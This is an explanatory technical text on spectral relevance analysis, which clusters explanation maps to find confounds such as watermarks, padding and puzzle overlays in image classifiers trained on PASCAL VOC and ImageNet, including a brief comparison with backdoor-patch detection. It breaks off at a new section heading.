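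Lapuschkin and colleagues used $L_{\text{sym}}$ so they could compare classes with different numbers of images. Without normalisation, a class might stand out merely because of its size or because its maps have unusually many links.

Von Luxburg prefers $L_{\text{rw}}$. The eigenvectors of $L_{\text{sym}}$ have small values for maps with few or weak links. A common extra step scales every row to the same length, which can magnify small errors in those values and put the maps in the wrong cluster. The problem is milder in a network with equal weights, where every map has at least k links. It is more of a concern with Gaussian weights, because an unusual map may have only very weak links.

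### How many eigenvectors and clusters

Keeping too few eigenvectors can give different groups the same coordinates. In the example with four bell curves, keeping only the first two would show two groups instead of four. Keeping too many adds differences unrelated to the groups. For the six maps, one eigenvector is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which only separates map 1 from map 2. Clusters based on it would divide images that the model treats similarly.

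The eigengap helps with this choice and the number of clusters, but only if the groups are distinct. Lapuschkin's team repeated one of von Luxburg's tests, with bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues were zero. At 0.4 they were no longer exactly zero, but the gap after the fourth was still clear. At 0.8 the curves overlapped so much that there was no clear gap. Even the horse maps, which contain a strong confound, had noticeable gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalues.

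With too few clusters, images with the confound share a cluster with images that lack it, and a reviewer may not notice what some of them have in common. Having too many clusters splits images with the same confound across several of them, but this usually adds only some review time, because a person can see that two clusters have the same watermark. It is therefore safer to use too many clusters than too few, as long as they stay large enough to show a pattern.

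### Choosing the final clustering algorithm

K-means is the usual choice for the last step, though von Luxburg sees no principled reason for it. It needs the number of clusters in advance and assigns every image to a cluster, including images that don't fit any of them. It can also give different results from different random starting points, so there is little reason to trust a cluster that appears in only one run.

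Density-based clustering, such as the DBSCAN algorithm, groups points in crowded regions and leaves isolated points unlabeled. This suits a search for small, tight groups among varied images. The analyst chooses a radius and how many points within it count as crowded, rather than setting the number of clusters in advance. A radius that is too small leaves most images unlabeled, and one that is too large puts nearly all of them in one cluster.

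Agglomerative clustering starts with each map as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest pair. An analyst can use the clusters from any stage, so a reviewer can first inspect a few broad groups and then the smaller groups within them. However, an early wrong merge remains in all later stages.

Anders and colleagues used agglomerative clustering with two clusters on the coloured digits, where they knew that each class contained both coloured and white examples. For ImageNet they tried several clustering methods. When the groups are distinct, the choice of method should make little difference. The analyst should be cautious about a candidate cluster that appears with only one algorithm.

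### Ranking classes by separability

A person can read the eigenvalue plots for the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, but reading a thousand for ImageNet would take far too long. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked classes by their second eigenvalue, which is lower the closer a class comes to splitting into separate groups. Anders and colleagues instead ranked them by a separability score, τ, which also takes account of how the maps cluster.

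The score compares two kinds of spread in the spectral embedding. Suppose a clustering divides the maps into $K$ clusters. Let $x_i$ be the coordinates of map $i$, $\mu_k$ the average of cluster $c_k$, and $\mu$ the average of all the maps. The within-cluster scatter and the between-cluster scatter are

$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x_i \in c_k}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

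Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the directions $v$ along which the clusters are furthest apart relative to their own spread. In other words, it maximises

$$\frac{v^\top S^{(b)} v}{v^\top S^{(w)} v}$$

The best value gives the separability $R(C)$ of clustering $C$. Since nobody knows the right number of clusters for each class, the method repeats the calculation for a set of clusterings, $\mathbb{K}$, and takes the average:

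$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

If the second eigenvector, (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), supplies the only coordinate for the six maps, the cluster averages are about 0.85 and −0.85. The between-cluster scatter is 1.458 and the within-cluster scatter is 0.256, so the ratio is about 5.7.

With three neighbours per map instead of two, the second eigenvector becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1). The same two clusters then have a between-cluster scatter of 0.89 and a within-cluster scatter of 1.33, so the ratio falls to 0.67. Because the ratio changes even though the maps do not, values of τ are comparable only between classes processed with the same settings. If the groups are completely separate, their within-cluster scatter is zero and the ratio is infinite. An implementation has to guard against this, for example by adding a small constant to the denominator.

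A program ranks the classes by computing τ for each one and sorting the results. Averaging over several clusterings makes the ranking less dependent on any one choice of $K$. In one analysis of ImageNet, Anders and colleagues varied $K$ from 2 to 32.

Reviewers can use the same score, τ, to choose which clusters to inspect within a class. Anders and colleagues removed one cluster at a time and recomputed τ. The cluster whose removal lowered τ the most had contributed most to the separation. Its images may not share a confound, because valid images that are very similar to each other can be just as clearly separated from the rest.

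### What the plots add

A spectral embedding with eight dimensions is hard to inspect. Two algorithms, t-SNE and UMAP, arrange the maps on a flat plot so that similar maps tend to lie near each other. A reviewer can colour the points by cluster, display the images behind them and look for groups missing from the labels. Lapuschkin and colleagues found one artefact this way. Their patch-based classifier relied on uniform background at the top of aeroplane pictures, and this pattern was easier to see in the t-SNE plot than in the eigenvalues.

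Distances in such a plot are not to scale. In crowded regions, t-SNE uses a smaller neighbourhood around each point, so a tight group and a loose one can appear about the same size. It also prioritises keeping neighbours together and does much less to preserve distances between far-apart points, so two islands on opposite sides of a plot may be at least as similar as two side by side. UMAP also prioritises close neighbours, so its plots need the same caution.

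An island can also be an artifact of the t-SNE settings. Perplexity sets roughly how many neighbours count for each point, and a low value can break a continuous range of maps into clumps. Lapuschkin's team used a perplexity of 7 and describe the method as insensitive to small changes in it, but a perplexity of 30 could still give a different picture.

It also doesn't mean much if an island matches a cluster label, because the plot and the labels are computed from the same data. Lapuschkin and colleagues made both from the same affinity matrix. For the plots, they converted each entry W into a distance, 1/(W + ε), where ε is a small number, so linked maps were close together and all unlinked maps were equally far apart. Anders and colleagues used the spectral embedding for both, which they say makes the plot and labels match closely. If the network of linked maps contains a misleading group,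 the plot and the labels will probably both show it.

An analyst can better check a suspected group by using the maps as they were before the embedding, counting the links that leave the group and comparing the distances between maps inside it with the distances to maps outside. Repeating the plot with other random starting points and settings shows whether the island is stable, but even a stable island shows only that the maps are similar.

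### Software

Three open-source packages cover the whole process. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) describe them in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* and say they needed the packages to find biased reasoning in ImageNet models.

- Zennit computes the relevance maps for models written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It assigns LRP rules to layers by type and position. It can also temporarily merge normalisation layers into neighbouring layers, which many networks need before the rules apply properly. Integrated Gradients is available as well.
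- CoRelAy builds the network, finds the eigenvectors and runs the clustering. Its ready-made SpRAy pipeline lets users replace individual steps. It can store intermediate results, so a change to the number of clusters does not force it to compute the eigenvectors again.
- ViRelAy is a web application for inspecting the results. It displays the images and their maps next to a two-dimensional plot and the cluster labels, and reviewers can bookmark groups and share them with colleagues.

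The sample pipeline for CoRelAy uses eight eigenvalues and runs k-means with many numbers of clusters. Its input is random noise, to keep the example short. K-means still divides the noise into as many clusters as the user requests, so finding clusters is not evidence of structure. As a control, an analyst can shuffle each grid cell's values among the maps of a class and run the same pipeline. The resulting τ is roughly the score to expect when the cells do not vary together.

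Users who already have relevance maps don't need these packages. Lapuschkin's team used the spectral clustering and t-SNE functions in scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library for Python.

### How the cost grows

Comparing every map with every other takes $n(n-1)/2$ distance calculations for $n$ images, so ten times as many images need about a hundred times as many comparisons. Storing all the distances soon becomes impractical too. The table is based on eight bytes per number and $k$ equal to the natural logarithm of $n$, rounded to a whole number.

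| Images | Pairs to compare | Full distance matrix | Neighbours per map | Links, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 million | 8 MB | 7 | 7,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 800 MB | 9 | 90,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 80 GB | 12 | 1.2 million |

The nearest-neighbour network avoids the storage problem because nearly all its entries are zero, and the software needs to store only the links. If the maps are compared in batches, the full matrix never has to be in memory. For very large classes, approximate search methods can find most of the nearest neighbours without comparing every pair.

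Finding all $n$ eigenvectors takes time roughly proportional to $n^3$, but SpRAy needs only the first few. Von Luxburg recommends iterative methods, such as the Lanczos method, that exploit the zeros in the matrix. These methods converge faster when the eigengap is large, so classes with no clear groups tend to take the longest.

Analysing one class at a time also greatly reduces the number of pairs to compare. A million images make about 500 billion pairs, but if they are split equally into 1,000 classes, there are only about 500 million pairs within the classes. The clustering is then quick, and most of the computing time is likely to go into making the maps, so it makes sense to save the maps and repeat only the clustering when trying new settings.

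## What the search found in PASCAL VOC and ImageNet

Researchers first ran the complete search in 2019 and 2020, on models that are now old. These runs are still useful examples because the researchers followed several clusters from the eigenvalues to a test of the suspected feature. Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photographs. Anders and colleagues then applied the method to ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images.

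### A near tie on horses

The older classifier in the PASCAL VOC study is a Fisher vector classifier. It describes the edges in many small patches of a picture, compares them with 256 typical patch patterns from the training set, and summarises the differences as a long list of numbers. It does this for the whole picture, for three strips and for four quarters. A linear classifier then computes a weighted sum of all the numbers. The neural network had already learned ImageNet's classes, and the team trained it further on PASCAL VOC pictures.

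The network performed better overall than the Fisher vector classifier, with a mean average precision of 72.12% against 59.99%. On horses the two were almost level, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Fisher vector classifier's score for horses looks odd compared with its scores for other animals.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
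| Cat | 59.92% | 81.10% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Cow | 47.60% | 61.10% |
| Dog | 42.28% | 76.17% |

A classifier that struggles with cows and sheep but not with horses may be using something other than the animal, or horses may simply be easier to recognise. The scores alone can't show which. When Lapuschkin's team compared the two models' scores class by class, the models differed most on birds, dogs and sheep. Horses, boats and aeroplanes, the three classes in which the clustering exposed a problem, did not stand out.

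### Four ways to recognise a horse

The team ranked the classes by their second eigenvalue, lowest first. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second, while cars came third with a noticeably higher eigenvalue. Horses came fourth when the team clustered the photographs themselves, and sixth for the network's maps.

The full set of eigenvalues for horses showed the same contrast. The gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues of the Fisher vector maps suggested three or four groups. For the photographs and the network's maps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, so each formed a single connected group.

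The team divided the Fisher vector maps into four clusters. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider. In another, it lay on wooden hurdles and other parts of a showjumping course. In the portrait and landscape clusters, it lay on the watermark, a copyright notice from an online collection of horse pictures. The watermark appears at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse pictures, usually towards the left.

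The design of the classifier helps explain why it learned the tag. Each quarter of the picture has its own set of numbers, so a mark that keeps appearing in the same corner gives the linear classifier a consistent signal. The network had an alternative to the tag because ImageNet classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a chestnut horse) had already taught it to recognise horse-like animals before it saw a PASCAL VOC picture.

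Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from reading individual maps, so for horses the clustering recovered a known confound.

### Removing the tag and adding it

To test the tag's effect, the researchers edited it out of a horse picture that the Fisher vector classifier had classified correctly. The classifier then no longer recognised the horse. The strong relevance in the corner disappeared from its relevance map, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The network's prediction and map hardly changed.

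They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher vector classifier correctly classified as not containing a horse. After they added the tag, it classified the picture as a horse. The earlier edit showed that the classifier needed the tag to recognise that horse, and this one showed that adding the tag was enough to cause a false detection.

These edits cover only a handful of pictures, so they don't show how many of the tagged horses the classifier would miss without the tag. A comparison across the test set covers more pictures but involves no editing. The Fisher vector classifier's recall, the share of horse pictures it found, was considerably higher for tagged pictures than for untagged ones. The network's recall was about the same for both.

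Both classifiers did better on horse pictures with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps highlighted the hurdle itself. The network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse in mid-jump from the front, so the horse appears tall and narrow, and the network did better on them because this pose is easy to recognise. The better results alone could therefore wrongly suggest that both classifiers relied on the hurdles.

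### The border around aeroplanes

The aeroplane class ranked third among the network's classes, and its eigenvalues rose unusually fast, with large gaps between several of the smallest. This structure arose partly because many of the photographs show a plane in a clear blue sky and many others show one on the ground at an airport. But the network's maps also contained a small, separate cluster that the team had not expected, in which much of the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture.

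Those edges were padding added to the original photographs. The network needed square inputs, so the team scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, padded the shorter side to the same length by repeating the outermost pixels, and cut out the central 227×227 pixels. A 4:3 landscape photograph becomes 256×192 pixels and needs 32 extra rows at the top and 32 at the bottom. After the crop, roughly 35 of these 64 rows remain, or 15% of the network's input. When the photograph shows a plane in the sky, the padding is a smooth blue band.

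This artefact came from the preparation of the images, so someone checking the original photographs would have had no chance of seeing it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the way pictures were made square affected the network's average "aeroplane" score. They compared the usual method with five others, and all five lowered the score for pictures of aeroplanes.

| Method | What the network sees at the edges | Effect on the "aeroplane" score |
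|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | Reflected parts of the photograph | Lower |
| Cropping to a square | The photograph itself, with the centre enlarged | Lower |
| Sky-blue padding | One colour taken from a test picture | Lower, but by less than with cropping |
| Random colour | One arbitrary colour per picture | Lower, by considerably more than with sky blue |
| Random noise | Random values that vary from pixel to pixel | The largest fall |

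The order fits the hypothesis that the network had learned to rely on a smooth, sky-coloured border. Noise, which is not smooth, lowered the score most, and a uniform border of the wrong colour lowered it less. In two example pictures, sky-blue padding raised the score slightly. Noise removed the relevance on the border, but the relevance map over the photograph itself barely changed.

A drop in score with noise would be weak evidence on its own, because an unfamiliar border might lower the score for any class. Pictures without aeroplanes provide a better check. Mirroring, cropping and noise also lowered their "aeroplane" scores, but a uniform border in a suitable colour raised them, which unfamiliarity could hardly explain.

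The position of the border also mattered. The team split the pictures without aeroplanes into about 3,800 landscape pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, and about 900 portrait pictures, which need it at the sides. Uniform padding raised the score less at the sides than at the top and bottom. This matches the original maps, in which the left and right edges had only weak relevance. The researchers suggest that a camera pointed at a plane in the sky leaves out rooftops and other objects near the ground, so the top and bottom of the picture are often empty.

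The researchers separately compared the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box around each object with the average inside it. For aeroplanes, the network relied little on the surroundings. They conclude that it used the border consistently, but not as its main evidence. They still expect the network to raise many false alarms on pictures from a camera pointed at the sky.

### Ranking a thousand classes

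In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019) computed the separability score τ for every ImageNet class and used it to choose which classes to examine first. They later expanded the study into *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*.

The researchers used VGG-16, a popular network that others had already trained on ImageNet. They computed maps for the roughly 1,300 training images of each class, always for the correct label. They kept the maps at their full size of 224×224 pixels instead of pooling them, and linked each map to its ten nearest neighbours rather than the eight given by the usual logarithm rule. Using fewer neighbours broke the classes into too many fragments, while using more made little difference.

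They also tried comparing maps with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which measures how the relevant points are arranged relative to each other and ignores where they lie in the picture. Shifting, rotating or mirroring a map does not change the distance, so in principle this solves the problem of marks that appear in different positions. It produced sensible clusters, such as one of great grey owls in which the relevance outlined the face. But they were much harder to interpret than those based on Euclidean distance, so the researchers went back to that simpler measure.

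These classes had the highest and lowest scores in the 2019 version:

| Highest τ | Score | Lowest τ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 4.77 | Sliding door | 0.41 |
| Stethoscope | 1.28 | Bannister | 0.42 |
| Book jacket | 1.14 | Pencil sharpener | 0.43 |
| Bottlecap | 1.13 | Thresher | 0.43 |
| Tennis ball | 1.13 | Wallet | 0.43 |

Laptops scored almost four times as high as the next class. The other 999 classes scored between 0.41 and 1.28, so most neighbours in the ranking differed only slightly.

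### Did the ranking match what people saw?

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues manually inspected the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. They judged whether each class contained a likely confound, then measured how well τ agreed with their judgments.

They used ROC curves for this. The curve shows how quickly a program going down the list of classes, from the highest τ to the lowest, collects classes with a likely confound compared with classes without one. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen class with a likely confound has a higher τ than a randomly chosen class without one. Suppose six classes, from the highest τ to the lowest, are labeled yes, yes, no, yes, no, no. The "yes" ranks higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a "yes" and a "no", so the AUC is 0.89. A random ranking would have an average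 AUC of 0.5.

The AUC was high for the 20 top-ranked classes but close to chance for the 20 lowest-ranked and the 63 random classes. The researchers say the AUC was near chance in those two sets because they found likely confounds there only sporadically.

They conclude that a high τ is an excellent indicator of a confound, but the curves support this less directly than they may appear to. Each curve describes the order within one set. The first shows that likely confounds were more common at higher scores among the top 20 classes, but it does not compare those classes with the rest. A better reason to start at the top of the list is that likely confounds were rare in the random set. Anyone following the ranking begins with 2% of the classes and has well-separated clusters to examine immediately.

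The sets were also small. If half of 20 classes had a likely confound, a random ranking would reach an AUC of 0.73 or more about one time in twenty. The estimate is even less certain when only a few classes in a set have a confound, as in the lowest 20.

Because the random classes' scores could come from anywhere in the ranking, their result suggests that τ is little help in choosing which class to inspect next, except at the extreme top. A low τ also doesn't rule out a confound, since the researchers found likely confounds even in the bottom 2%.

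A confound can leave τ low if it is rare, changes position, or appears in nearly every picture. In the last case, the class has no contrasting group for the confounded pictures to separate from. Some features, such as the bare torsos in the "swimming trunks" class, also separate better inside the network than in pixel maps.

A more basic limit of the experiment is that Anders and colleagues supplied the correct answers themselves, based on the ImageNet label descriptions and what they call their subjective understanding of the images. They mention no independent judges. Any confound they overlooked counted as absent, so the ROC curves don't measure how τ performs on confounds that people fail to notice. The researchers also judged only whether a class contained a likely confound, and needed further tests to establish whether the model's predictions depended on it.

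### The clusters behind the high scores

The "laptop" class got its score from a cluster of nearly identical pictures. They show the same computer, drawn by software from the same angle on a white background, with a different design on each lid. Anders and colleagues consider this a confound. It is a less clear case than a watermark, because the pictures do show laptops and mainly share the lid's exact outline and position.

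In "garbage truck", a cluster of pictures shared a yellow watermark in the bottom left corner, and the maps highlighted it consistently.

The "stole" class had two unusual clusters. In one, the pictures had digitally rounded corners and apparently came from the same photographer. The effect of the corners is hard to isolate because every picture that has them also shows the same person in the same blue stole. In the other cluster, the stoles were on mannequins with a wooden head, and the model relied on the head to recognize the class.

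The "carton" class contained two artefacts: a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre and another in Latin letters at the bottom right. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* traces the Latin-letter watermark, which many other classes share, to the trading site Alibaba. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that the mark in that corner is often a domain name or a timestamp.

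The researchers also found stethoscope images with padding above and below the picture, mountain bike images with a grey border, and jigsaw puzzle images with a puzzle pattern pasted over an ordinary picture. The puzzle pattern had at least three variants and also appears in some of ImageNet's validation images.

### How much did each artefact matter?

In the 2019 version, Anders and colleagues tested several of these features by adding each one to pictures of other classes and measuring the change in the probability that the model gave to the feature's own class. They also edited the features out of validation pictures that contained them. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with the number of pictures in brackets.

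| Feature and class | Added to other classes | Removed from its own class |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded corners, stole | +0.04 (2,000) | −17.6 (10) |
| Mannequin head, stole | +0.8 (10) | −37.1 (13) |
| Puzzle pattern 1, jigsaw puzzle | +1.6 (2,000) | −1.5 (44) |
| Puzzle pattern 2, jigsaw puzzle | +84.2 (2,000) | −91.6 (44) |
| Puzzle pattern 3, jigsaw puzzle | +95.4 (2,000) | −93.1 (44) |
| Grey border, mountain bike | +0.01 (2,000) | +2.1 (17) |

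Two of the three puzzle patterns almost completely determined the prediction. When either was present, the model classified nearly any picture as a jigsaw puzzle, and without them it usually failed to recognise the puzzles. The third pattern had little effect, although it came from the same class and search.

The two features of the "stole" class fall in between. Neither made the model classify other pictures as stoles, but removing them made it much less confident about real ones. It still usually recognised real stoles, since "stole" fell by less than one place on average in its ranking of classes. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because they come from only 10 and 13 pictures.

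Changes in rank can also make an effect look larger than it is. Rounded corners moved "stole" up by 58 places on average among the thousand classes, while its probability rose by only 0.04 points. Most classes have a probability close to zero for any picture, so a tiny change can move one past dozens of others. The grey border moved "mountain bike" down by 101 places, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They found similar borders in other classes, including espresso makers and guillotines, which may be why the border did not indicate mountain bikes in particular.

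The 2020 version tested the artefacts more broadly, on 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers added one artefact at a time to every validation picture and compared the overall accuracy of two versions of the model. One was trained further on the original pictures. The other received the same training, but with the artefact added at random to pictures of all classes, so that it no longer indicated any one of them. If the second version did much better on the altered pictures, the first must have been relying on the artefact.

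- The puzzle pattern caused the first version's accuracy to collapse. The second version recovered to about 50%.
- The Chinese watermark also mattered. The second version was clearly more accurate than the first.
- The mannequin head made only a slight difference.
- The garbage truck watermark, the rounded corners and the Alibaba watermark had little effect on either version.

Anders and colleagues expected a larger effect from the garbage truck watermark, which had formed a tight cluster with strong relevance. They point out that the other two marks are small and sit at the edge of the picture. Random cropping during training may often have removed the Alibaba watermark, which also appears in so many classes that it is a poor guide to any one of them. The comparison did not include the laptop cluster, whose pictures share a whole object, which cannot be pasted over another picture like a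 watermark.

An earlier experiment with the garbage truck watermark had given a somewhat stronger result. The researchers fine-tuned VGG-16 on five classes, once with the original pictures and once with the watermark added to all of them. The first model scored 98.2% on ordinary validation pictures and 96.4% when every picture had the watermark. The second scored 99.8% on both. The watermark had a measurable effect, but the 1.8-point drop amounts to only four or five of the 250 validation pictures.

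Accuracy over all classes also mainly measures how often the watermark makes the model mistake something else for a garbage truck. Garbage trucks are only one class in a hundred, so accuracy barely changes when the model misses garbage trucks that lack the watermark. An artefact with little effect in this test could still matter to someone who needs to find garbage trucks.

### Watermarks in later models

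Later work showed that the Chinese watermark was a problem well beyond cartons and VGG-16. *Mark My Words* (2023) examined 20 networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, several ResNets and GoogLeNet. The researchers added watermarks to sample images and measured how well each of a network's 1,000 class scores distinguished marked images from clean ones. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 class scores were sensitive to Chinese watermarks. The paper also cites an earlier finding by Li and colleagues that transparent Chinese watermarks lower accuracy on the ImageNet validation set by an average of 10.6%.

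Researchers still use watermarks to test newer models, though the effect depends on how a model was trained. *SwordBench* (2026) overlays ImageNet pictures with transparent text that names a class, such as "church". It tests CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on pictures paired with text, and DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone. *SwordBench* suggests that DINOv2, unlike the other two, does not learn to attend to such text.

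## Grouping images by activations and learned concepts

A network's internal activations can make it easier to group images in which the same watermark appears in different places. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern at every position in the image. If an analyst averages each channel over all positions, a layer with 512 channels gives 512 numbers per image. A channel that responds to the watermark then has about the same average wherever the watermark appears. The 512 numbers are an embedding of the image, which an analyst can cluster in the same way as pixel maps.

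Averaging works less well for small marks. On a 14×14 grid, a channel with the value 10 at two positions and 0 everywhere else averages about 0.1. Taking the maximum keeps the 10 but also keeps chance responses to a single spot. Both methods discard position, which makes it harder to find an artefact that stands out mainly by its location, such as a band of padding that looks like sky.

### What the network represents and what it uses

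An analyst can cluster a layer's activations, which show what the network represents, or its relevance scores, which measure how much each part of that representation contributed to one class score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes these relevance scores as it works backward from the class score to the pixels.

The two can group the same pictures differently. Suppose three units in a late layer respond to a mane, a watermark and a wooden fence, respectively. The score for "horse" is 2 × mane + 3 × watermark. The fence unit has no weight for this class, perhaps because it helps to recognise another class.

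| Picture | Activations (mane, watermark, fence) | Relevance (mane, watermark, fence) |
|---|---|---|
| A: watermark, no fence | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 6, 0 |
| B: watermark and fence | 1, 2, 6 | 2, 6, 0 |
| C: neither | 4, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 |
| D: fence, no watermark | 4, 0, 6 | 8, 0, 0 |

All four pictures get a score of 8. Clustering by activations separates pictures with a fence from those without one, because A is closer to C (a distance of 3.6) than to B (6). Clustering by relevance separates the watermarked pictures from the rest, because A and B have identical relevances and are both 8.5 away from C and D.

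Activation and relevance also differ in real networks. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) report in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that an image can strongly activate a unit that contributes little to the prediction. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) plotted ImageNet images from eight classes of cat-like animals using the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The classes separated more cleanly by relevance than by activations. Because the plot shows classes rather than confounds, it is only indirect evidence that relevance would help in a search for confounds.

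Activations are still worth clustering in some cases. Computing them requires only a forward pass, without propagation rules or a choice of output. Clustering them can also reveal a feature that the current classifier ignores but that a later classifier built on the same layers might use.

### Why backdoors are easier to find than confounds

Anders and colleagues tested how well activations alone reveal a planted patch. They made two versions of CIFAR-10 with a 3×3-pixel patch. In the first, the patch was a confound that appeared on 25% of the airplane pictures. In the second, it was a backdoor that they added to 10% of all pictures, relabeling each one "airplane". They trained a small convolutional network on each version and computed an outlier score that Tran and colleagues had devised for finding backdoors.

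Let $a_i$ be the activations for image $i$, and $\hat a$ their average over the $n$ images with the same label. The score uses the covariance matrix $M$, which records how the activations vary together:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\hat a)(a_i-\hat a)^\top \qquad s_i = \big((a_i-\hat a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $v$ is the top singular vector of $M$, the direction along which the activations vary most. An image gets a high score if its activations lie far from the average in that direction.

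The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor, so every picture with the patch scored higher than every picture without it. It was only slightly above 0.5 for the confound.

For example, this can happen in a set of eight pictures labelled "airplane", two of which have the patch. One unit responds to aeroplane parts and a second responds to the patch. The first unit has a value of 4 for half of the genuine aeroplanes and 10 for the other half.

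| Version | Picture | Aeroplane unit | Patch unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confound | Aeroplane with patch | 4 or 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Confound | Aeroplane without patch | 4 or 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Backdoor | Frog with patch | 0 | 8 | 62 |
| Backdoor | Aeroplane without patch | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Backdoor | Aeroplane without patch | 10 | 0 | 24 |

In the confound version, the pictures differ most in how strongly they show aeroplane parts, so the direction $v$ reflects that difference and not the patch. In the backdoor version, the frogs have no aeroplane parts, so the patch alone has to produce the label. The frogs therefore differ from the aeroplanes on both units, and $v$ points directly at them. Anders and colleagues give much the same explanation. They add that the score detects unusual pictures in a class rather than the patch itself, and that aeroplane pictures with the patch are not unusual.

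The experiment is weaker evidence against clustering activations in general. The score uses one direction, while clustering can use many, so a patch that hardly affects the first direction may still show up in a later one. The backdoor also appeared in 10% of the dataset, compared with 2.5% for the confound. The network may have made little use of the confound, since it could recognise those aeroplanes without it. Anders and colleagues conclude that the search needs explanations of the predictions, but they then tested relevance clustering on a different planted confound, colour in handwritten digits.

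### Choosing a layer

Relevance can be computed at every layer, and the choice of layer affects which groups stand out. Anders and colleagues clustered relevance from VGG-16 at the input and at several convolutional layers up to layer 10. They computed the separability score τ at each layer and examined three ImageNet classes closely.

| Class | Layer with the highest τ | Likely confound | Its rank among 32 clusters |
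|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Input | The same computer-drawn laptop | First |
| Mountain bike | Input | Grey border and watermark | First |
| Swimming trunks | Layer 4 | Men's bare upper bodies | Third |

A cluster's rank reflects how much it adds to τ. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters ranked above the confound contained similar but valid pictures of trunks, so a reviewer who opened only the top cluster at the best layer would have missed the confound.

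The researchers suggest that simple artefacts separate best at the input and complex ones deeper in the network, though three classes are too few to establish this. A border has nearly the same pixels in the same place every time, whereas a torso varies in pose, size and position, and only a deeper layer responds similarly to all its forms.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The team represented an artefact as a direction in a layer's activations, mixed it into the training examples of all classes half the time, and retrained the later layers to ignore it. This worked best at the input for the jigsaw pattern and at layer 10, the deepest of the three layers they tried, for the mannequin head. However, the test examples contained the same computed direction instead of the real artefact, so success depended on that direction representing the artefact well.

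Since nobody knows beforehand how complex the confound is, it is sensible to run the search at the input, a middle layer and a late layer, and to inspect several clusters from each. Choosing one layer by its τ for a few familiar classes could miss confounds in other classes. The researchers also warn against comparing the size of τ between these three classes, because only the differences between layers within a class are meaningful.

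### Relevance for one concept at a time

An ordinary relevance map adds up the contributions of all channels, so it shows where the evidence is but not what the network recognised there. Concept relevance propagation separates these contributions by running an LRP backward pass from a class score and, at a hidden layer, setting all relevance to zero except that of one chosen channel before continuing to the pixels. The resulting map shows where that channel's evidence came from, and its scores sum to the channel's contribution to the prediction.

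To find out what a channel represents, Achtibat and colleagues select the images in which its relevance is highest, rather than those in which its activation is highest. In VGG-16, for example, they found a channel whose contribution to "dog" was highest in pictures of fur. The name "fur" is their interpretation of those pictures.

In their analysis of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, the ordinary map was strongest on the head, especially on the eye and a red stripe. When they split the relevance by channel, the largest contribution came from a channel that responds to dots. The dots were mostly on the bird's body, so someone looking at only the ordinary map would probably have named the wrong feature.

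With hundreds of channels per layer, nobody can read all these maps for a whole class. Dreyer and colleagues therefore describe each image by a vector $\nu$ of its channels' relevance scores and summarise the vectors of each class. They fit a Gaussian mixture, which models the class as several overlapping clouds of points:

$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Cloud $i$ has centre $\mu_i$, shape $\Sigma_i$, and a share $\lambda_i$ of the class. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way of recognising the class, and is illustrated by the closest training image. As with k-means, the analyst has to choose the number of clouds.

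The difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows how a new prediction departs from a prototype. If a typical flamingo has relevance 5 on feathers, 4 on red and 1 on water, and a new picture has 5, 1 and 4, the differences are 0, −3 and +3, so the model relied less than usual on the colour and more than usual on the water.

The researchers applied this to three types of network trained on ImageNet, on bird species and on CIFAR-10. On 20 ImageNet classes, they compared ways of scoring the channels and report that relevance gave better prototypes than activations. Several ImageNet prototypes pointed to likely confounds, such as cats sitting in cartons or buckets, dogs with tennis balls, and white wolves and lynxes behind fences. Others revealed tigers mislabeled as "tiger cat" and buses mislabeled as "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage. Some classes had a prototype based on blur because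 many of their images were low-resolution.

The prototypes are more useful than the outliers for finding confounds. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a watermark, the mixture model may well give them their own cluster, and a new watermarked picture will then look typical.

### Searching among the network's units

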